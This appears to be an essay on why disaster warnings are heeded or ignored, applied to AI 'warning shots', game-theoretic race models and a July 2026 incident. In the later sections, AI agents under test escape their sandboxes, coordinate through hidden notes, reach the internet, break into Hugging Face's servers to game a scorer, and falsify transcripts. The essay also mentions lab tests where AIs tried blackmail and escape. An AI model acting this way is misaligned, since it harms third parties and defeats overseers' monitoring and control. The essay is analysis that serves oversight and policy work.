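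A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government admitted it only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. On 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One requires a country to notify others of an accident whose radiation might reach them, and the other sets out how countries can ask for help.

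The Option Space argues that the two conventions adopted after the Chernobyl accident, on early notification and on emergency assistance, would have taken years without the IAEA. Even the Mine Ban Treaty, which governments hurried through by unusual methods, took 14 months. The Soviet Union was already a member of the IAEA, which had both nuclear experts and people who could draft treaties. The agency had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects shortly before the accident, so the drafters had existing text to work from.

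Two other nuclear accidents led to less international action. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, produced no treaty, since little radiation escaped and the United States could fix its own rules. American power companies did set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and operators worldwide set up a similar one after Chernobyl. Fukushima received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan.

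Governments agreed the 1986 conventions quickly partly because the conventions required so little. Notifying neighbouring countries of an accident takes little effort, and neither convention required anyone to build safer reactors. Governments did not agree a treaty on reactor safety until 1994.

### Minds, organisations and interests

Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins use the term "predictable surprise" for an event that catches an organisation off guard even though its leaders had the information needed to anticipate it. In *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (2006), Bazerman argues that people usually look for a single cause of such failures, but that they normally have cognitive, organisational and political causes together.

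The cognitive causes overlap with the biases in *The Ostrich Paradox*. Bazerman adds a preference for harm by inaction over harm by action. The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people about a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would kill a smaller number. Many would not accept a single death from the vaccine, even when refusing it meant five more deaths overall. If such biases are the main problem, we would expect people to heed warnings of harm that is close and easy to picture. This fits Pinatubo well but fits the computer repairs badly, since nobody had experienced anything like the failure experts predicted.

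An organisational explanation instead predicts that a warning succeeds when acting on it is somebody's job. Bazerman notes that no single American agency was responsible for preventing an attack like 11 September. Suzanne Raine makes a similar case in *Wise warnings matter even more in this age of pandemics*, published by Engelsberg Ideas. She wants a designated body to issue each kind of warning and complete clarity about who leads the response, as with hurricanes or terrorist threat levels. The alert levels at Pinatubo are close to what she describes. But she also suggests that an analyst deciding whether to warn should ask whether the event is more likely than not. By the cost-loss rule, that threshold is far too high when precautions are cheap.

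The political explanation is that a small group facing a large loss from a precaution lobbies harder than a large public whose members would each gain a little. Bazerman mainly blames oil, coal and car companies for American inaction on climate change. If this explanation is right, we should expect action once the group drops its opposition, as DuPont did over CFCs.

Bazerman's three kinds of cause are so broad that any disaster will involve some of them. Hindsight also makes his examples look stronger than they were. He writes that sealing every cockpit door, for about $1 billion, would have prevented the attacks of 11 September. Perhaps it would have, but in 2000 this was one possible precaution among many. He also thought the belief that new technology would solve climate change was probably an illusion, but the fall in the cost of solar power suggests that the optimists were less mistaken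 than he supposed.

According to Bazerman, leaders have to recognise a threat, give it priority and mobilise resources, and they can fail at any of these steps. He thinks the US government failed to give climate change priority. In *Missed opportunities* (Harvard Gazette, 2014), he said that when people ask whether they failed to notice or noticed and failed to act, "the answer's often somewhere in the middle".

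### Failures of persuasion

Some political scientists put more of the responsibility on the people who warn. In *Warning about war* (2020), Christoph Meyer (not the Meyer who ran the hurricane experiments), De Franco and Otto studied how three governments and three international organisations received warnings about conflicts in Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine. They conclude in *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019) that earlier researchers had counted too many documents as warnings. Most reports on foreign politics were not presented as warnings, or they hedged the point or hid it among routine news.

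Meyer (2020) writes in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* that effective warners tend to know the decision-makers personally, share their political outlook, have a good record and take some professional risk. They say how likely the harm is and recommend something that officials could do today. In one of the most successful warnings his team found, warners told politicians that a conflict would upset evangelical Christian voters and might lose them an election. In 2001 European governments acted early against ethnic fighting in Macedonia, partly because they had just been through the war in Kosovo.

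This approach predicts that a well-made warning from a trusted source will succeed. Pinatubo supports it, and so does the failure of the weakly worded brief of 6 August 2001. But it can't explain Hurricane Pam or Exercise Cygnus, where the officials in charge had written down the danger themselves and needed no persuading. The warning about evangelical voters succeeded by appealing to the politicians' interests, so it supports the political explanation at least as much as this one. Meyer himself thinks we should be sceptical when leaders say they did not notice a warning.

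### Recognising a good warning in advance

Richard Clarke, who had warned the White House about al-Qaeda, later wrote a book with R. P. Eddy about experts whose accurate warnings others ignored. They call these experts Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Clarke's article *Cultivating Cassandras*, in The Pennsylvania Gazette, describes their checklist, the "Cassandra Coefficient", which covers the warning, the decision-makers, the person who warns and the critics. IBM reports that these four parts contain 24 factors, each of which the user scores as high, medium, low or absent.

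One factor is whether people reject the warning because such a thing has never happened. According to MIT News, Clarke told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that another sign is that real Cassandras show their data to other experts and invite them to prove it wrong. This is a sensible test, and Rajan and the Jogan geologists would have passed it.

Clarke and Eddy built the checklist from people who turned out to be right, so nobody knows whether failed prophets would score lower. Ralph Gonzalez, a reader of Clarke's article, pointed out that he could start a blog for every large city, predict an economic collapse in each, and be right about a few of them without deserving any attention. A good record doesn't settle whether a new warning is right either. James Hansen was roughly right about temperature in 1988, but his newer warning, which Clarke cites, depends on ice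 sheets, which are a different problem. He warns that the sea could rise by several metres in as little as 50 years, far more than the IPCC expects.

In their favour, Clarke and Eddy also applied the checklist to possible future dangers, including gene editing, asteroids and artificial intelligence. They published those judgements in 2017, so others can eventually check them.

Ikani proposes grading warnings instead of sorting them into successes and failures. Her typology has three dimensions, each with five grades from full success to complete failure. The analytical dimension covers whether officials understood the threat correctly and in time, the process dimension covers whether the warning reached the right people, and the political dimension covers whether those people were receptive.

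| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in Britain | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea, 2014 (EU) | Moderate | Near success | Significant failure |

The American case shows why this helps. The intelligence agencies knew by 2015 that Russian hackers were inside the Democratic Party's computers. An FBI agent called the party's switchboard, which transferred him to the general help desk, and an employee who took a later call doubted that he was from the FBI. The party took nine months to cooperate fully. The analysts weren't the problem, but reformers would look for better ones if they were told only that the warning had failed.

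However, a warning can fully meet Ikani's standard even if the harm still occurs, as she says of the American warning about Ukraine in 2022. Her dimensions correspond to the first five of the six steps but not the last, carrying out the decision. That is fair when judging intelligence officers, but it would exclude much of what went wrong after Cygnus.

### Five conditions, and 15 cases

The Option Space asks a narrower question, which is when a shocking event leads to an international agreement. It lists five conditions:

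- an existing institution with the expertise and standing to bring countries together
- clear evidence of what caused the harm
- harm that crosses borders
- political interests that favour cooperation
- a solution that is ready to use

The list draws on the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics coincide. Such moments are brief, so somebody has to be ready to use them.

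Most of the cases in the earlier chapters called for a national response rather than a treaty, so the table below adapts the conditions. "Body in charge" means some organisation had the skill and authority to act. "Clear cause" means experts agreed where the danger came from. "Interests aligned" means the people who had to act stood to gain more than they would lose. "Response ready" means they knew what to do and were able to do it. The ratings are rough judgements, and other people would rate some cases differently.

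| Case | Step that failed | Body in charge | Clear cause | Crossed borders | Interests aligned | Response ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unheeded** | | | | | | |
| Armero | Decide | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Pearl Harbor | Assess, communicate | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Barbarossa | Believe | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yom Kippur | Assess, believe | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
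| 11 September | Communicate | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| 7 October | Believe | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fukushima | Decide | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Katrina | Decide, carry out | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| COVID-19 (Britain) | Carry out | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2008 crisis | Believe | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Climate change | Decide | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
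| **Heeded** | | | | | | |
| Ozone | None, but took 13 years | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Pinatubo | None | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Year-2000 repairs | None | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Chernobyl conventions | None, but after the disaster | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In eight of the 11 unheeded cases, the warning failed at least partly because people did not believe it or did not decide to act on it. Few of the warnings failed because nobody noticed the danger.

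Aligned interests are the only condition that all four heeded cases clearly met, and none of the six unheeded cases that were not attacks met it. A ready response does not distinguish the two groups, since people had a response available in eight of the unheeded cases. A clear cause does not distinguish them either. Harm that crosses borders may help governments agree on a treaty, but COVID-19, the financial crisis and climate change also caused such harm, and the warnings about them went unheeded. Whether a relevant institution already existed distinguishes the groups slightly better than cross-border harm does.

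### Who pays and who benefits

The cost-loss rule can express this. The person who decides will tend to compare only his own share of the loss and the cost, and to act when

p × l > c,

where l is the part of the avoided loss that would have fallen on him, and c is the part of the cost that he bears. Suppose a disaster has a 5 per cent chance of happening, and a $20 million precaution would avoid a loss of $1 billion. The precaution saves $50 million on average, so society should buy it. A company that would suffer the whole loss will buy it too. But a company that pays the whole cost and would suffer only a tenth of the loss compares $5 million with $20 million, and does nothing.

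The firms that repaired their computers were like the first company, because the machines and the customers were their own. The United States was in the same position on ozone. TEPCO, the Texas power companies, the mortgage lenders of 2005 and Louisiana's elected officials were more like the second company.

This explanation fails for surprise attacks. Stalin and the Israeli generals had as much to lose as anyone, and alerting troops would have been a small burden by comparison. They misjudged p, the probability of an attack. The cognitive explanation fits these cases better, though the enemy was also trying to mislead them. The organisational explanation fits 11 September best, because the people who needed certain files did not have them. The political explanation fits the other cases best, though explaining the financial crisis requires both politics and mistaken beliefs.

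Fifteen cases are too few to prove this. If chance alone had decided which four warnings people heeded, the probability that all four would come from the eight cases with aligned interests is about 5 per cent (70/1,365). But the table has five conditions, and any of them might have matched the heeded warnings this way. If each condition held in eight cases, independently of the others, the probability that at least one would match by chance is about 23 per cent.

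The ratings for interests were also made by somebody who knew the outcomes, and who may have assumed that people who acted had an interest in doing so. For ozone and the computer repairs, we have separate evidence about who stood to gain. We have less for Pinatubo, and a critic could fairly say that interests became aligned only when the scientists persuaded people that the volcano was about to erupt. Without Pinatubo, there are three cases in which people heeded the warning. One of those responses followed a disaster, and another may have been partly a waste of money.

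## The argument from past failures to AI warning shots

Governments heeded the warnings about the ozone layer and Mount Pinatubo, so it would be wrong to say that an AI warning shot is bound to fail. The pessimists' argument can be put more modestly, in three premises:

1. Clear warnings have often failed to bring adequate action in time.
2. Warnings about AI will share the features that made earlier warnings fail.
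3. The time left after an AI warning may be shorter than societies have needed.

Therefore, nobody can rely on an AI warning shot to bring an adequate response. This could be true even if most warning shots did bring one. A smoke alarm that sounds in six fires out of ten is worth having, but it isn't reliable.

### Soares on dangerous viruses

In 2022, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants a halt to advanced AI development, used COVID-19 to predict how governments would respond to the dangers of AI. He focused on gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus in ways that can make it deadlier or more contagious. Few scientists do this work, governments pay for much of it, and no large industry depends on it, yet governments had not agreed to ban it even after a pandemic that killed millions. Soares concluded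 that they would not agree to restrain AI, where companies have far more money at stake and the danger is harder to picture.

Nobody has established whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, so the pandemic was not a clear warning about laboratory research. Soares could reply that even a small chance of a leak justified a ban, and by the cost-loss rule he would have a good case. But governments have sometimes restricted this research. The United States stopped funding some of it in 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, and resumed in 2017. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause in federal funding. The first pause suggests that small accidents can prompt action, though the action may not last.

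Critics also objected that governments can fail at an easy task and still manage a harder one. They cited the year-2000 computer repairs and the American programme that helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle nuclear weapons. Soares's defenders answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. Whether that is true depends on what governments need to do. The earlier successes are encouraging if a few countries have to regulate a few companies, but much less so if every country has to stop building advanced AI for decades.

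### Disasters caused by weaker AI

Soares and MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky added another argument in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the 2025 online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think people would not survive a conflict with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Any disaster that people survive will therefore probably come from a weaker AI, and people may learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

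Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the early signs to be ambiguous. They point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. In laboratory tests, AIs have already tried to blackmail people and to escape, but the tests were contrived and the public was mostly unconcerned.

SARS gives some support to the worry that a small disaster can lead people to underestimate the next one. British planners assumed that the next new disease would be no worse than SARS. But Taiwan took SARS as a reason to prepare for something worse, so a small disaster can also lead people to prepare for a larger one.

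### An AI-assisted pandemic as a test case

In 2026 some supporters of a halt drew up criteria for an effective warning shot and applied them to several possible events. They thought a pandemic that someone started with AI's help would do well on some criteria and badly on others.

| Criterion | Would the pandemic meet it? |
|---|---|
| Timely: governments can still prevent the larger danger | Uncertain, since they would be busy with the pandemic while AI development continued |
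| Visceral: people feel its effects | Yes |
| Sudden: it happens quickly enough to be a single moment | Yes |
| Unexpected: it changes what people thought plausible | Yes |
| Attributable: people blame AI | Doubtful |
| Backlash: people turn against further AI development | Doubtful, since doctors would be using AI to fight the disease |

Attribution is difficult because a virus may carry no trace of the software that helped somebody design it. An AI company might be able to produce the incriminating conversation, but only if it had kept its records and was willing to come forward. The attacker might also have divided the work among several accounts, or used a model on his own computer.

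A list like this makes success look unlikely, because an event has to pass every test. If an event has an independent 70 per cent chance of passing each of the six tests, it has about a 12 per cent chance of passing them all. But there may be several events, and with five independent ones, the chance that at least one passes every test is about 47 per cent. Not every test is necessary, either. Programmers fixed the year-2000 problem even though it had caused hardly any visceral harm and experts had expected it for decades.

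The backlash criterion depends on what one thinks governments should do. It comes from people who want AI development to stop, so they would count better hospitals and stricter controls on synthetic DNA as a wasted opportunity. Someone mainly afraid of pandemics would call the same measures a good response.

### Whether AI warnings share the old weaknesses

The strongest support for the second premise comes from looking at who pays for precautions and who benefits from them, which also best predicted which past warnings people heeded. An AI company bears most of the cost of delaying a model but would suffer only a small part of the harm from a global disaster. That makes it more like TEPCO than like the banks that repaired their own computers.

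Warnings about AI can also stay inside a company, as the CIA's knowledge of two hijackers stayed inside the agency. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) discusses an allegation that OpenAI's systems flagged a user's violent conversations and the company did not alert the authorities. The user later carried out a school shooting. Under the proposed criteria, this case would not go to an international body, because AI had not caused the attack. That limit seems reasonable for a body concerned with AI accidents, but somebody else would then have to make sure companies pass on such evidence.

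Unlike the earlier cases, AI may produce many small failures before a large one. A town below a volcano might see one eruption in a century, while a company can study thousands of faulty answers in a week. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends that companies investigate each emergency, update their safety policies and rehearse their response regularly. Companies sometimes act on small failures. In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini model's ability to generate images of people after finding a problem with the results.

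Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI companies can learn in this way. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe and redesigned the spacecraft. AI developers usually can't trace bad behaviour to a faulty part, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. An anonymous OpenAI employee gave a similar account after the company's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. The employee told TIME magazine, in remarks that appear in *OpenAI model hacks into HuggingFace during cybersecurity*, that models had escaped from their test environments before. The employee said the company always tried to patch the gaps but could not patch everything "a creative AI can do".

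So the company had learned from repeated failures to fix particular weaknesses, but not how to prevent the next escape. This is still better than learning nothing, but frequent small failures can also make people less alarmed, as Egypt's yearly military exercises did in Israel before 1973.

The strongest objection to the second premise is that AI developers now give the warnings themselves. Tobacco and oil companies paid people to cast doubt on the danger. By contrast, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that people could lose control of self-improving AI. Some companies have also acted. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic said on 30 November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a newly trained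 frontier model to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the delay.

People do not always believe a company's warning, since they may suspect the company of advertising how powerful its products are. Even independent reports of the July attack met with disbelief. A Platformer journalist posted on the social network Bluesky about AI agents leaving notes to help later escape attempts, and was surprised by the hostile replies (*A big week for AI denialism*). However, replies to one person on one network are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

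### A race in which the cost of disaster cancels out

Even developers who believe the warnings may keep going because they expect their rivals to. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) claims to show mathematically that a warning shot will not slow such a race.

He imagines two countries, each able to deploy an extremely powerful AI. The leader deploys first and pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe, and the leader wins a prize worth V. Otherwise both countries suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are

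leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = −(1 − π)D.

The first line minus the second gives the advantage of leading. The disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels, leaving πV − I. A country therefore prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/π, however terrible the disaster would be.

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, π is 80 per cent and D is 1,000. Leading has an expected payoff of −130, but following is worse at −200. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 12.5, where leading becomes better than following, to 262.5, where deploying the AI becomes worthwhile in itself.

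The table shows how a warning might change the decision. The figures are invented, and V and I stay the same throughout.

| Belief | Leader | Follower | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| The disaster would cost twice as much | −330 | −400 | 70 |
| It would cost twice as much, and π is only 50% | −960 | −1,000 | 40 |
| It would cost the leader 1,000 but the follower only 600 | −130 | −120 | −10 |
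| The rival's AI has only a 70% chance of being safe | −130 | −300 | 170 |
| The rival's AI has only a 70% chance, and the disaster would cost twice as much | −330 | −600 | 270 |

The second row shows Tan's main result, that a warning changes nothing if it only makes the disaster look worse. But people would also learn from most accidents that AI is less safe than they had thought, as in the third row. This reduces the advantage of leading, though in the example π would have to fall below 10 per cent to remove it.

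The result reverses in the fourth row, which drops the assumption that both countries would suffer equally. Tan admits that real countries might have different amounts to lose, but leaves this for later work. Equal suffering is plausible for human extinction but less so for smaller accidents, which may mostly harm the country or company that caused them. The Soviet Union, for example, suffered more from Chernobyl than its rivals did.

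In the last two rows, a country thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, so a greater danger gives it a stronger reason to win the race. Tan thinks the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all reasoned roughly like this. If he is right, a warning shot could speed up the race among the people who take it most seriously.

The assumption that somebody will deploy the AI anyway matters more than the assumption of equal suffering. The follower faces an expected loss of 200 only because the leader goes ahead. If both countries hold off, neither suffers anything. In the first row, a country that expected its rival to hold off would also hold off, since zero is better than −130.

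A warning can even create this incentive to wait. If the prize is 300 and D is 1,000, a country gains 30 by deploying even when its rival would have waited. If a warning doubles D, deploying loses it 170, so each country would rather wait if the other does. In a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, published by the research organisation RAND in 2025, mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes countries deciding whether to start a race, while his describes a race already under way.

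That difference is real, but countries in a race can still stop if each can check on the other. Tan himself says that reliable monitoring would let a country slow down while its rival was clearly far behind, though he expects a sprint near the end. A promise to stop if everybody else does might also help. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that a cautious company that paused alone would drop out of the race and lose its influence, so it recommends that companies publicly support a coordinated slowdown instead.

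Tan's conclusion is also narrower than his abstract suggests. He allows that a warning shot could work if it led governments to change the payoffs. They could require a developer to post a large bond, forfeited if it deploys an AI without a safety certificate, or they could make the winner share the prize. If the two sides split the prize equally, neither gains anything by going first.

Recent behaviour only partly fits the model. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026 after one of them got unauthorised internet access. A company that cared only about winning would probably not have done this. But OpenAI said that the pause hurt its competitive position, and asked for common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind. Both its pause and Anthropic's six-week delay were voluntary, and a company under more pressure might not do the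 same.

### How much time a warning would leave

The third premise depends on when superintelligence might arrive, which nobody knows. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, said in late 2026 that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* that AI capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year if trends continue, but adds that it might not.

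Earlier responses give some idea of how long governments need to act. Governments adopted the two Chernobyl conventions five months after the explosion and signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole. The table shows the chance that a warning shot would leave enough time for each kind of response, assuming the warning shot is equally likely to come at any moment between now and superintelligence.

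| Time until superintelligence | At least 5 months left | At least 28 months left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 58% | 0% |
| 3 years | 86% | 22% |
| 10 years | 96% | 77% |

These chances are probably too high. AI has to become quite powerful before it can cause an alarming accident, so the warning is more likely to come late. For a treaty that would cost companies money, the 28 months before the Montreal Protocol are a better guide to timing than the Chernobyl conventions, which demanded little.

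So the third premise is very strong if superintelligence is a year or two away and fairly weak if it is ten years away. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator of the July attack calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. Someone who expects slower progress has less reason to think it might be the last.

### What comparisons with other technologies can prove

Many people would object that none of the earlier disasters involved anything like AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and found that researchers often mention the differences. Uranium is easier to monitor than software. Governments controlled nuclear research from early on, but private companies dominate AI. After Hiroshima nobody doubted what a nuclear weapon could do, while experts still disagree about what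 AI could do. Researchers also have only one nuclear history to study, and can't see what would have happened if governments had chosen differently.

Hatz nevertheless thinks such comparisons are useful, partly because they show what has failed before. The argument about warning shots uses history in the same way. A few clear failures are enough to count against the belief that a sufficiently frightening event always makes people respond sensibly, even if AI differs from the earlier dangers in many ways. They can't establish how likely governments are to ignore an AI accident.

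The nuclear case also shows that a strong reaction can still fail. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. Hatz reports that governments in those years seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, apparently because it expected it to preserve America's lead, and an arms race followed. An AI treaty could face the same problem, since a freeze is most attractive to whoever is ahead.

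### Doing nothing, doing too little and speeding up

People who say that a warning shot would fail may mean different things. One is that it would get hardly any response. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes how an attacker used two AI models, Claude and ChatGPT, against nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, and argues that this should have been the biggest warning shot up to that time. Few people noticed the attack. Better incident reporting would help with this kind of failure.

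Perhaps more often, people respond but do too little. OpenAI's repeated patches are one example, and a law that required companies to report accidents but gave nobody the power to stop them would be another. Publicity helps less in these cases, because the people in charge already know about the problem. They need a reason to pay for a larger response, or somebody who can force them to.

A warning can also speed up the development of the dangerous technology. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans took it as a warning that they were falling behind. Within a year Congress passed a law to spend far more on education, and the National Science Foundation's budget roughly tripled by 1959. This was quick and energetic for a government, but it was a response to the danger of losing a race. An American government might react in the same way to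 an alarming Chinese AI.

This last possibility is the most troubling, because a stronger warning could make the outcome worse. The response probably depends on which danger people already have in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some American officials used the 11 September attacks to justify invading Iraq, a largely unrelated country whose government they already wanted to overthrow. They think politicians already worried about superintelligence could similarly use a minor AI disaster to get it banned.

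### Why some people expect warning shots to help

The more hopeful writers do not usually claim that a warning shot would be enough by itself. *What happened*, a commentary on the July attack, expresses hope that such events will make politicians, companies and the public treat AI safety more urgently. It stresses the importance of "clean" warning shots, in which AI is unambiguously at the centre. Such events would leave no doubt about AI's role, but people would still have to choose the right response.

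The best evidence for optimism is that American voters are already worried. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the Democrats' large victory in the November 2026 elections. If so, politicians have an electoral incentive to act, which they lacked before Katrina.

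He also explains why this may not produce a strong law. The Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. They need 60 votes to pass most bills in the Senate, which he considers possible, but President Trump opposes binding rules and can veto them. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even with every Democrat in favour, a bill would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects more agreement on narrower measures, such as making companies protect their models from theft. A warning shot could plausibly win over a few more Republicans, whose votes would matter in a case like this.

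A warning is more likely to help if somebody has already prepared a response. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, concede that there is not enough political will to halt AI development. In the meantime, they want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide. This would include an emergency plan and ways to monitor the large collections of computer chips that developers need. People who disagree about whether to halt AI development could still agree that governments should be able to do it.

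Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, goes further in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) and says governments should ban superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The three premises support not waiting, but whether a ban is right also depends on how likely a catastrophe is and what the world would lose by giving up the technology. The Off Switch is easier to justify because governments could build it without deciding to use it, much as a town can install sirens without evacuating. But it would cost far more than sirens, many countries would have to cooperate, and Barnett and Scher acknowledge that an authoritarian government might abuse it.

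## A recent AI case: the Hugging Face attack and the response to it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data on its website. (An agent is a model that can take actions on a computer, such as running programs.) In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. The six steps of a warning apply twice in this case, first to the signs of trouble that OpenAI had for two months before the attack, and then to the attack itself, which became a warning to governments and other companies.

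### What the agents did

On 7 July OpenAI restarted a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well agents can break into software. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI left out the safeguards its public products have. It relied instead on sealed-off computer environments to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

The agents got around both restrictions. They left notes for one another on an internal service for downloading software and used the same service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report.

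OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

They think the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI would score the test. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. The agents attacked another company to get around this check, which OpenAI had not actually included. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote in its reasoning that the break-in was "clearly unethical".

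The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* thought these terms were much too restrictive and wanted the kind of access that American crash investigators get. The investigators found OpenAI forthcoming, but the events of May were outside the scope of their investigation, so most of what we know about the earliest signs comes from OpenAI itself.

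### Two months of signs

OpenAI had strategic warning. According to the California attorney general, the company had itself been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. More specific signs began in May.

| Date | Sign | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged notes and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue |
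| 4–5 July | The software service failed, and staff found that someone had taken control of it | They took it offline and closed the gaps they knew about |
| 7 July | | They restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and rebuilt their message board | Nobody intervened |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | They investigated and began stopping the tests |

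OpenAI's staff were better at observing what the agents did than at assessing it. The staff who responded on 27 June knew that agents were using a message board and moving through the network, but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI treated the takeover as a security fault it could repair. The repairs wiped the message board, but only as a side effect.

Communication failed too. The leaders who handled the July outage did not realize that the agents were cooperating, although other staff had seen the message board in May and again a week before the outage. This resembles the CIA's handling of the two hijackers.

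It is harder to say whether anyone disbelieved the warning. OpenAI's account does not describe a senior manager who heard the full warning and rejected it. The people who restarted the tests on 7 July apparently thought they had fixed the problem, but the agents were back on the internet a day later.

The decision of 27 June looks poor even without hindsight. The test environment existed to contain the agents, and stopping one test would probably have been much less disruptive than the delays that followed the attack. But outsiders don't know how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. OpenAI's own verdict differed slightly between two documents it published on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the shorter account that they "should have".

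OpenAI already had software checking models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, though OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers checked, so software that relies on such records could miss misbehaviour.

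Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

### The California lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about the safety of its testing. No court has ruled on his claims. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

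Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents when he sued, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The article cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted documents.

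Another allegation concerns 20 September, when an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. Bonta says OpenAI noticed within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours. In August, OpenAI had announced that staff should pause an activity after an alert in the most severe class unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was false. If the allegation is true and the September alert was in that class, OpenAI made a sensible decision after July and then failed to carry it out.

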